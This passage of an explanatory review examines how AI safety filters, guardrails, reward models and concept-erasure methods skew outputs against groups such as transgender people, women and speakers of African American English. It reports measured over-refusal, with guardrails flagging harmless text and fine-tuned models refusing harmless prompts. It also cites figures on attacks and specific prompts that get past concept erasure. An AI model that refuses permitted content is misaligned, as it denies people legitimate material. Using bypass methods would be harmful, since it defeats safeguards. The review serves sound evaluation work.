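If a model produced equal numbers of sentences like these about transgender and cisgender people, those about transgender people would make up 44.1% of what passed Llama Guard 3, 43.7% with MD-Judge and 36.0% with Qwen3Guard. However, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than sentences about men.

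These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences already flagged by at least one of four other filters, of the kind developers use to clean training data. In a separate set of 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged, each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. The researchers did not break those rates down by group. Suppose a guardrail flagged 4% of ordinary sentences about cisgender people, and the ratio between its rates for transgender and cisgender people was the same as Qwen3Guard's. Sentences about transgender people would then fall from 50% to 49.4% of delivered text, rather than to 36%.

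The sampling method may also have widened the gap. One of the four filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sampled sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The guardrails' flags matched this filter's more closely than those of the other three, so the guardrails may have been reacting to sexual words rather than to the mention of a transgender person. If so, a model's sentences about a transgender politician or athlete would trigger them less often than the sampled sentences did.

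The most extreme result has the same problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and 6.5% of those that mentioned Western Europeans. But the list of sexual words had flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, so many of them were probably sexual.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. This is a share of flagged sentences, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also probably higher than it would be for flagged text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them.

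The two students weighed the harm of keeping a document against the harm of removing it, which is different from deciding whether a chatbot should say the same thing. They gave the same answer in 85% of cases, but two people can't represent the range of opinion about offensive language. Still, some flags look like plain mistakes. Qwen3Guard, for instance, applied the label "controversial", which Stranisci and colleagues counted as unsafe, to a sentence about how doctors examine warts. One student objected that removing it would deprive patients of useful health information.

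### Slurs that communities have reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that outsiders use to insult them, and use it to express pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether moderation systems distinguish reclaimed uses from insults. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way.

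Chance and Chang tested four systems built for moderation and four general language models, along with Perspective API, an older tool. None agreed reliably with the community members. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Most did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative.

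WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. If a service used it to check a novelist's dialogue and it behaved the same way, it would reject every affectionate use of these words. Retrying would not help, because only drafts without the word could pass. WildGuard also flagged nearly all the hostile uses, so it was in effect filtering out the words themselves.

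Giving a system better instructions helped in some cases. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, takes a written policy as input along with the text. When Chance and Chang added to the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones, so the change would let through more reclaimed posts but also more insults. Giving general models definitions of reclaimed and hostile use improved the results of some but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat.

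People, not language models, wrote the posts, and WildGuard's developers designed it to check chatbot conversations. A chatbot's replies also usually come with a conversation that could clarify who is speaking, while a single post may not make this clear. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these systems misclassify reclaimed language than of how much of it they remove from chatbot replies.

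### Choosing the highest-scoring picture

A service can also reject pictures that break no rule. In best-of-N selection, it generates N pictures for a prompt and delivers only the one with the highest score from a reward model, which is trained to rate a picture's quality or how well it fits the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether these scores depend on the race and gender of the people shown.

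Researchers used several models to score sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward, two models trained on people's preferences between pictures, generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which estimates how well a picture fits its text, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people lowest.

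Gender mattered most when the text named an occupation. The reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. Men also scored higher for many jobs with a female majority, but women did not score higher for jobs with a male majority. The gaps were smaller in a set of pictures that included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the models could score those details as well as the person.

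Even a modest gap in scores can have a large effect on best-of-N selection. Suppose a generator draws two groups equally often, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If one group's average is half a standard deviation lower, its share of delivered pictures falls as the number of candidates rises:

| Pictures generated per request | Lower-scoring group's share of delivered pictures |
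| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.1% |
| 4 | 37.4% |
| 10 | 31.5% |

A safety filter that rejects 1% of pictures can't shift the balance this far, but choosing the best of ten rejects 90%. The half-point gap is hypothetical, and Abdel Magid and colleagues did not measure the output of best-of-N selection. Their matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and backgrounds, which could account for some of the gaps they found.

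A separate experiment adjusted the random noise behind each picture in small steps to raise the picture's score from a reward model. Optimizing for PickScore, another model trained on preferences, raised the share of pictures that a detector flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Of the pictures that had shown people who were not White, 89.2% ended up showing White people with HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward.

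The procedure creates new pictures instead of choosing among existing ones, so these figures don't measure rejection. If all four candidates for a prompt show Black doctors, best-of-four selection will deliver a Black doctor, but adjusting the noise could produce a White one.

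## Does filtering the training data distort less?

A company can also apply its classifiers before training, by deleting flagged items from the training data. The trained model should then produce fewer outputs that need rejecting. But if the filter deletes more images of one group than of another, the model may draw that group less often, even in pictures that no filter would flag.

### OpenAI's two models

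In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, and set the thresholds to catch nearly all such pictures, even if that meant many false positives. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a model more later, but that making it forget something is much harder. The filters deleted about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted pictures were false positives.

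To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit material when asked for it, as OpenAI intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", where the unfiltered model drew more men than women, the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested that the dataset might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased against pictures of women. It then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

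Those percentages seem too small to explain the CEO pictures. If equal numbers of captions had mentioned women and men before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8% (86 of 180). Perhaps the filters deleted a much larger share of the pictures of female executives, or perhaps training magnified a small shift. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so the size of the change is also uncertain.

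### Reweighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI corrected for the filters by reweighting the images that remained. In its example, a dataset is half cat images and half dog images, and a filter deletes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Out of 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, so a model trained on them would probably draw about two cats for every dog. Counting each dog image twice during training restores the balance.

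In a real dataset, nobody can list every kind of picture that a filter has made rarer. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If P is the estimated probability that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset, then

weight = P / (1 − P)

A picture with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. In the animal example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones. P for a dog is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, which gives a weight of 1.5. P for a cat is 0.43, which gives a weight of 0.75. Each dog again counts twice as much as each cat, although nobody had to specify that the filter treated the two animals differently.

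OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a very powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. It would then give every remaining picture the same weight, since they all passed the filter, and the weights would be useless. A simpler classifier picks up only broad features, such as the presence of a dog, and gives more weight to pictures whose features became rarer after filtering.

After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further on the reweighted data, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the bias. OpenAI meant the correction only to undo the filters' effect, so the original surplus of male CEOs remained. The correction also couldn't restore any kind of picture that the filters had removed completely.

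### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

In 2023, OpenAI loosened the broad filters on sexual and violent training images for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. According to the system card, the change enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the card gives no figure for the reduction.

In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the pictures of people tended to show young White women, so women were not scarce overall. The looser training-data filters may have contributed, but OpenAI reports similar tendencies in DALL·E 2. The looser filters probably also left more sexual imagery in the training data, which would have led the output filter to flag more images and trigger more steered second runs.

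### DeepMind's comparison of the two filters

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compares data and output filters on the same text model. The DeepMind researchers started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

To test data filtering, they scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API, the older moderation tool that Chance and Chang later tried on reclaimed slurs. They then trained new models only on documents that scored no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

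The test of output filtering used the original model, unchanged, to write up to four continuations of each prompt. A separate classifier scored each continuation, and the system delivered the first with a score below 0.01. If all four scored 0.01 or higher, it delivered the one with the lowest score, so the user always received some text.

The prompts were 100,000 fragments of web text, some of them toxic. Welbl and colleagues collected 25 continuations for each and recorded how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

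| Filter | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Data filter, 85% of documents kept | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Data filter, 22% kept | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A prompt is counted if at least one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so these figures are much higher than the share of toxic continuations. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, 0.31 would mean that about 1.5% of the delivered continuations were toxic, and 0.41 about 2.1%.

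The output filter did better than the strictest data filter, even though Perspective was used both to select the training data and to grade the results. But the two methods used different classifiers and thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show which removes less harmless text for the same reduction in toxicity.

The data filters also made the model worse at ordinary prediction. On a test that requires keeping track of a long passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% with the strictest filter. An unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. But people who read samples of the generated text found little difference between the methods in grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt.

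### What the losses by group cover

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text about different groups. They used the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A higher loss means worse prediction. With the strictest data filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic, which means the model typically gave the correct token 16% less probability than before. On the documents most likely to be toxic, the loss rose by 0.9, and the model typically gave the correct token 59% less probability.

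The comparison by group used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The original model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Data filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. It also raised the loss more for the three ethnic minorities than for European Americans. Hispanic Americans saw the largest increase, although the original model had predicted the sentences about them best.

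The result was similar on a set of tweets, where the data filters worsened predictions of African American English more than predictions of what the researchers call White-aligned English. A likely reason is that Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

These measurements all concern the data filters. For output filtering, Welbl and colleagues calculated only upper limits on the increase in loss, and only for gender and ethnicity. If the system always delivered the best of four attempts, the limits would be between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. Welbl and colleagues warn against interpreting these similar limits as equal treatment.

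The problem is that an output filter changes the probability of a whole text, while the loss spreads that change over all its tokens. If a text has n tokens and passes with probability a, filtering raises its loss per token by at most

−ln(a) / n

Suppose a filter blocked 99% of texts about actresses, each 100 tokens long. The loss would rise by at most 0.046 per token, less than any of the limits above. Small differences in loss therefore can't show that a filter is fair, and Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution about data filters. Their experiment is good evidence that data filtering harmed some groups more than others, but it can't show whether output filtering would have harmed them less.

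The original model was trained on C4, which already excluded pages containing words on a block list. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this filter disproportionately removes African American Language. The comparison therefore measures only the added effect of a second filter, and probably understates the total effect of filtering on this dialect.

Later work also found that filters remove data unevenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters removed harmful text but also increased the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found a similar effect in a filter that doesn't target harm. That filter, which uses CLIP to select image-caption pairs, dropped captions with LGBTQ+ terms at higher rates than those with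 other identity terms.

Filtering both the training data and the outputs may concentrate the errors. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original DeepMind model's continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest data filter. Data filtering had made toxic text rarer, so harmless mentions of gay people probably made up more of what the classifier still flagged. An output filter with the same weakness would then reject fewer texts, but a larger share of them would be harmless texts that mention gay people.

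### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

For images, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on datasets of about 8 million pictures that differed in their share of unsafe ones. They generated 10,000 pictures with each version, using 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures and 1,000 safe prompts. A classifier judged the results:

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
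| --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Before filtering, 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe. Removing all of them eliminated only about a fifth of the unsafe output. On safe prompts, about 1% of the generated pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data.

One possible explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe training pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only pictures that four different classifiers all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the dataset, but the unsafe share of the output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that a model can combine elements of safe pictures into unsafe ones. Some of the remaining 13.6% may also be classifier error. For the model trained with no flagged pictures, the four classifiers' estimates of the unsafe share ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

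*MONET* (2026), an open dataset that had 118.6 million pictures after safety filtering, also deleted every picture that any classifier flagged. Its developers accept some false positives to miss fewer unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues ran their own four classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs that had passed MONET's filters. Each classifier flagged between 0.9% and 3.4% of the photographs, and together they flagged 6.1%. The four rates add up to 6.6%, so the classifiers mostly flagged different pictures. When a single flag is grounds for deletion, a bias in any one classifier is enough to make a group rarer in the training data.

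Friedrich and colleagues found that removing the flagged 1.2% barely changed standard scores for realism and for how well pictures matched their prompts. But these scores are averages over thousands of pictures, and the researchers did not measure who appeared in them. A shift from some female CEOs to almost none could leave such averages nearly the same, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

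The experiment also suggests that an output filter would still be useful after data filtering. Friedrich and colleagues used the model trained on no flagged pictures to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. None of the 16 was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, only some were unsafe for another 40%, and all were unsafe for 2%. A service with an accurate output filter could therefore find an acceptable picture for nearly every prompt by retrying.

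### Why a data filter's effects spread

In one idealized case, filtering the training data would distort the results as much as an output filter that uses the same classifier and retries until something passes. Welbl and colleagues imagine a model that exactly matches its training data. Someone filters its outputs and trains a second model to imitate what passes, which is equivalent to training on filtered data. If the second model also learns perfectly, its distribution is the one given by the rejection formula, p(x)a(x)/A.

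Real models use the same weights to produce many different pictures, rather than learning a separate probability for each one. A photograph of a woman in a bikini can therefore affect how the model draws women, water and arms, and deleting it removes the information it provides about all three. This could explain how a filter for sex and violence changed the pictures of CEOs.

If OpenAI had instead applied its classifiers to the unfiltered model's pictures of CEOs, most would probably have passed, because few would have been sexual or violent. The ratio of men to women would have changed very little, since an output filter preserves the relative odds of the pictures it always passes.

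Filtering can also affect subjects that often appear alongside the deleted ones. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues found that two models trained without most pictures of children drew mothers who looked older, and one of them also had more difficulty drawing playgrounds.

A model trained on filtered data may also contain less information about the material it is supposed to avoid. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on their models' internal values, and its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest data filter.

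More precise deletion can limit the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while preserving their other knowledge, either by deleting whole documents from the training data or by deleting only the relevant tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, deleting tokens harmed the models' other knowledge less, because the rest of each document stayed in the training data.

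### When to use each filter

An output filter is the better choice if the forbidden material is closely related to material users should still receive. A company that wants to block pornography but allow pictures of breastfeeding can correct an output filter's mistakes by retraining a small classifier, whereas correcting a data filter's mistakes requires more training of the image model. Customers with different policies can also share one model if each has its own output filter.

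Keeping harmful data can even make a model easier to control later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of toxic content, to a language model's training data. The versions trained on more of this text were more toxic at first, but ended up less toxic than the others after the researchers steered them all away from toxicity. A company that filters its data heavily could lose this advantage.

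Filtering the training data makes more sense when an output filter would otherwise reject most of the model's attempts. It also works better for some subjects than others. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, nudity and sexual content in the output rose consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, but hate and self-harm content did not. Pictures of weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset, but including them raised the unsafe share of the output by only 0.8 percentage points. Deleting them therefore takes many pictures out of the training data for little gain in safety.

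The case for filtering the training data is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can switch off the output filter. Even then, further training may weaken the protection. Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all rated safe. The unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly matching that of the original model whose training data was 5% unsafe.

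## Does training the model to avoid flagged outputs distort less?

A model trained only on safe pictures can still produce unsafe ones, so a company may want to train it to avoid them. If this worked perfectly, users would receive the same distribution of pictures as from an exact output filter, and the service would not generate pictures only to withhold them. But the training changes weights that the model also uses for everything else.

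### Deleting examples and redacting outputs

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, distinguish deletion from redaction. Deletion aims for the model that would have resulted from leaving certain examples out of the training data. Redaction aims for a model that doesn't produce certain outputs, whatever examples it learned from.

They illustrate the difference with a model that can learn only normal distributions. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution, and the developer wants no outputs more than 1.5 from the average. The original model puts 13.4% of its outputs there. If the developer deletes every such example, the remaining examples have a variance of

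1 − 2 × 1.5 × 0.1295 / 0.8664 = 0.552

where 0.1295 is the height of the curve at 1.5 and 0.8664 is the share of examples that remain. Their standard deviation is therefore 0.743. A model refitted to them learns a narrower bell curve, but the curve still extends past 1.5, and 4.3% of the new outputs fall in the forbidden region. (Kong and Chaudhuri's illustration uses 80 samples, while these figures assume unlimited data.)

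| Distance from the average | Original model | Exact output filter | Deletion and refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 | 68.3% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 18.4% | 21.2% | 13.5% |
| More than 1.5 (forbidden) | 13.4% | 0% | 4.3% |

Deletion does worse than the filter because it leaves some forbidden outputs and makes unusual but acceptable outputs rarer. A more flexible model could learn a sharper boundary between acceptable and forbidden outputs, but deletion would still fail if the unwanted outputs were never in the training data. For example, an image model can produce blurred pictures even if every photograph it learned from was sharp.

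### Training against the forbidden set

Kong and Chaudhuri's redaction method is for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image model with two parts. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

To redact a trained GAN, the developer continues training it, counting only the acceptable training pictures as real. The fake examples are a mixture of the generator's own pictures and forbidden ones, so the discriminator learns to reject a forbidden picture even if it is a genuine photograph. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the ideal generator would then produce the training distribution with the forbidden set removed and everything else scaled up. If the original model matched its training data exactly, an exact output filter would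 deliver the same distribution.

The developer can define the forbidden set with a list of examples, a yes-or-no check or a classifier with a threshold. If the developer uses a classifier, any outputs it wrongly flags become part of the forbidden set, so even perfect redaction would remove them.

In one test, Kong and Chaudhuri took a model already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and trained it further to avoid producing airplanes. Airplanes fell from 13% of the output to about 1% after 30 passes through the data; the original training took 200. When they instead deleted airplanes and similar pictures from the training data and retrained from scratch, 6.2% of the output was still airplanes.

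Redaction also did better on FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better). When each of the other nine kinds was removed in turn, FID was between 28 and 37 with redaction and between 39 and 49 with deletion. But FID doesn't show whether the remaining kinds kept their proportions. During redaction, the random numbers that had produced an airplane gradually came to produce a different object with a similar overall look. Redaction might therefore favor kinds that resemble airplanes, whereas exact rejection would spread the airplanes' share over the other nine kinds in proportion to their original shares.

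Another experiment targeted ambiguous pictures that looked like several objects at once. The training data contained none that met the researchers' definition, so there was nothing to delete. Redaction reduced the share of generated pictures that were ambiguous from 2.3% to 1.7% and improved FID from 36.2 to 26.6.

Kong and Chaudhuri object to output filters because the filters use memory and time whenever the model runs, and anyone who receives the model can remove them. *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (2023) extends their work on redaction to models that take prompts. For each forbidden prompt, the developer chooses an acceptable one and trains the part of the model that processes prompts to treat the first like the second. A request for a bird with a white belly could then produce a bird with a belly of another color. As with silent substitution by a service, the user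 gets pictures for a different prompt without being told.

Kong and Chaudhuri point out that the prompt "a day in the park" might occasionally produce a violent picture, which their redaction method would not prevent. An output filter could catch it. They also believe that filtering is the only solution for a closed-source model, since redaction requires access to the weights.

### Fine-tuning on what passes

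A company can also use its output filter to choose training examples. Lee and colleagues, who showed that exact rejection changes a model's distribution least, used that result to design a method called ThinkSafe for language models that reason before answering. It has three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model answers a set of harmful and harmless prompts. For the harmful ones, an added instruction tells it to refuse.
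2. Llama Guard 3 checks the answers, and the developer discards those it labels unsafe.
3. The developer trains the original model further on the remaining answers.

For harmless prompts, the training target is the model's own distribution after filtering, p(x)a(x)/A. The target for harmful prompts differs somewhat, because the added instruction changes the relative odds of the acceptable answers.

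Training on accepted outputs also teaches a model the filter's mistakes. In the earlier swimmer example, an image model that learned perfectly from the delivered pictures would draw acceptable bikini pictures 8.7% of the time instead of 10%. If the company later corrected the filter, the original model would go back to delivering 10%, but the retrained one would stay at 8.7%.

The same could happen with Llama Guard 3, which flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people in Stranisci and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether ThinkSafe's models wrote less about any group.

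Imperfect learning adds a second source of distortion. Lee and colleagues define the fitting error, δ, as the KL divergence of the trained model from its target. The chance that an answer fails the filter is then at most 1 − e^(−δ). For harmless prompts, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ from the original model's average by at most

(1 − A) + √(δ/2)

If the filter accepts 99% of harmless answers and δ is 0.02, at most 2% of the trained model's answers fail the filter, and an average score can change by up to 0.11. Filtering accounts for 0.01 of that limit and the fitting error for the other 0.10. Filtering the original model's outputs instead would give a limit of 0.01. The actual changes could be much smaller.

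The table gives results for seven models. Harmful answers are averaged over three tests, and reasoning scores over four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% → 37.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% → 22.5% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 5.8% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
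| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 5.6% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0% → 55.9% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% → 39.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% → 24.9% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7 → 67.6 |

The models became safer with little loss of reasoning ability, and some improved. However, Llama Guard 3 both selected the training answers and graded the harmful ones, so harmful answers it tends to miss would have counted as safe in both steps. Six of the seven models also refused a few more harmless prompts each.

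A model's own answers were generally better training material than fixed refusals. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on fixed refusals, it refused 83.6% of harmless prompts and its reasoning score fell to 40.6.

Another experiment filtered the model's answers without instructing it to refuse. The model answered each prompt five times, and the prompt was kept only if all five answers passed. A prompt with an acceptance probability of 0.9 is kept 59% of the time (0.9^5), compared with 3% for a probability of 0.5. The training set therefore consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled safely. On Qwen3-8B, the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%.

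### Filtering and retraining repeatedly

A small skew can grow if each model learns from the filtered output of the one before. Suppose a model draws women and men equally often, and the filter passes 0.815 of the pictures of women and 0.993 of those of men, as LAION's CLIP-classifier did with harmless photographs from GCC. The company trains a new model on the accepted pictures, filters its output in the same way and repeats the process. If each model copies the delivered shares exactly and the pass rates stay the same, then after n rounds

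odds of women to men = (0.815/0.993)^n

| Rounds | Women's share with CLIP-classifier | Women's share with Stable Diffusion's checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 48.1% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 46.2% |

The continued fall in women's share depends heavily on the assumption that the pass rates stay the same. If a second model copied the accepted pictures in every detail, a hard filter would reject none of its pictures, and women's share would stay at 45.1%. The share keeps falling only if each new model again produces pictures that the filter rejects.

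Real models are probably somewhere in between. In the bell-curve example, the refitted model still put 4.3% of its outputs in the forbidden region, down from 13.4%. Deleting those and refitting again would leave 2.2%, so later rounds of filtering would still have an effect, but a smaller one.

Fresh data can stop the decline. If half of the training pictures in every round come from an unfiltered collection with equal numbers of women and men, the model's share of women levels off at about 45%, even with constant pass rates. If only a tenth of the pictures are fresh, it levels off at about 22%. The company could prevent the decline altogether by reweighting, counting each accepted picture of a woman 1.22 times as much as one of a man (0.993/0.815) to restore the even split after every round. But it would have to know the pass rates, and correcting for gender would not correct for clothing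 or pose.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reviews experiments in which training models on their own output reduced quality or diversity, and describes adding real data in each round as an effective remedy. Such training can also increase bias, as some features become more common and others disappear. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) notes that the outcome seems to depend on how developers generate the data and how much human data they keep.

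### Detoxified models and African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about these side effects in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tried four ways to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One trained it further on non-toxic text. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, left its weights alone and steered its word choice as it wrote. In the fourth, the model generated ten continuations and an output filter delivered the least toxic.

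Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which doubles if the model typically gives each correct token half as much probability. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Strong steering with GeDi increased that ratio to almost 400.

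These figures concern steering, not training or filtering. The researchers left the output filter out of the perplexity comparison because it doesn't change the underlying model's predictions. They included it when crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. The continuations of tweets in African American English were lower in quality with all four methods, and they more often changed the subject.

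The crowdworkers rated every method except further training as less fluent than the original GPT-2, so the study is poor evidence that training distorts more than filtering. Xu and colleagues blame the labeled data behind all four methods, in which African American English and mentions of minorities were labeled "toxic" disproportionately often. DeepMind's comparison found the same kind of harm from data filtering, so both studies suggest that a biased classifier does harm at whatever stage a company uses it.

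### Erasing a concept from an image model

Developers now often erase a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from an image model. A method called ESD does this using the model's own predictions. At each step in making a picture, the original model predicts which noise to remove, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions shows how the word changes the picture. The developer then trains a copy of the model to change the picture in the opposite direction when the prompt contains that word.

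Such edits can damage concepts that often appear together with the erased one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted it for a person. They used CLIP to check whether each picture matched "person" better than any of 80 unrelated objects. They also measured how often the models still drew nudity, both on ordinary test prompts and under an attack designed to recover the erased concept:

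| Model | Nudity, no attack | Nudity under attack | Pictures recognized as a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 35.2% | 56.8% | 97% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 53.4% | 89% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 61.8% | 95% |
| AGE | 0.2% | 27.3% | 79% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 65.5% | 36% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 19.6% | 11% |
| ReCARE | 0.0% | 11.1% | 94% |

Kim and colleagues developed the last method, ReCARE. It collects words for harmless things that appear alongside nudity and trains the edited model to respond to those words as the original model did. The result suggests that much of the damage is avoidable, at least in this test.

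People who checked the pictures also found that erasure often removed harmless concepts. But they could still make out degraded figures in many of STEREO's pictures, so its 11% doesn't mean that the other 89% contained nobody. The ranking also depends on the recognition software. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn scored highest in their table, although they describe it in the text as one of the weakest.

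An accurate nudity filter would not have this side effect. It would reject the nudes that the original model generated for "a person" and pass images of clothed people unchanged.

Erasing objects causes similar damage. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased concepts such as "cat" and then prompted the model for similar ones, such as "tiger". The original model drew the similar concept recognizably 85% of the time. Four of the five erasure methods tested lowered that to between 64% and 66%. The fifth, UCE, lowered it only to 83%, but the model still drew the erased concept 42% of the time, more often than with any other method.

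Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found larger losses with more detailed prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest losses for those closest to the erased concept. Erasing "red car", for example, affected red buses. The methods also left gaps. After they erased a broad concept, such as "vehicle", prompts that named a specific kind, such as "car", got around the erasure in more than 80% of attempts in six categories.

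The evidence on groups of people is weaker. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studied CLIP, describes the effects of such edits on fairness as "largely underexplored". For image generators, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared pictures for neutral prompts, such as "a person", with pictures for prompts that specified a man or a woman. Its score is positive if the neutral pictures look more like the pictures of men. Erasing unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised the score from 0.005 to between 0.006 and 0.011 with all four methods tested on it. A fifth method, applied to version 2.1, lowered the score from 0.009 to −0.002.

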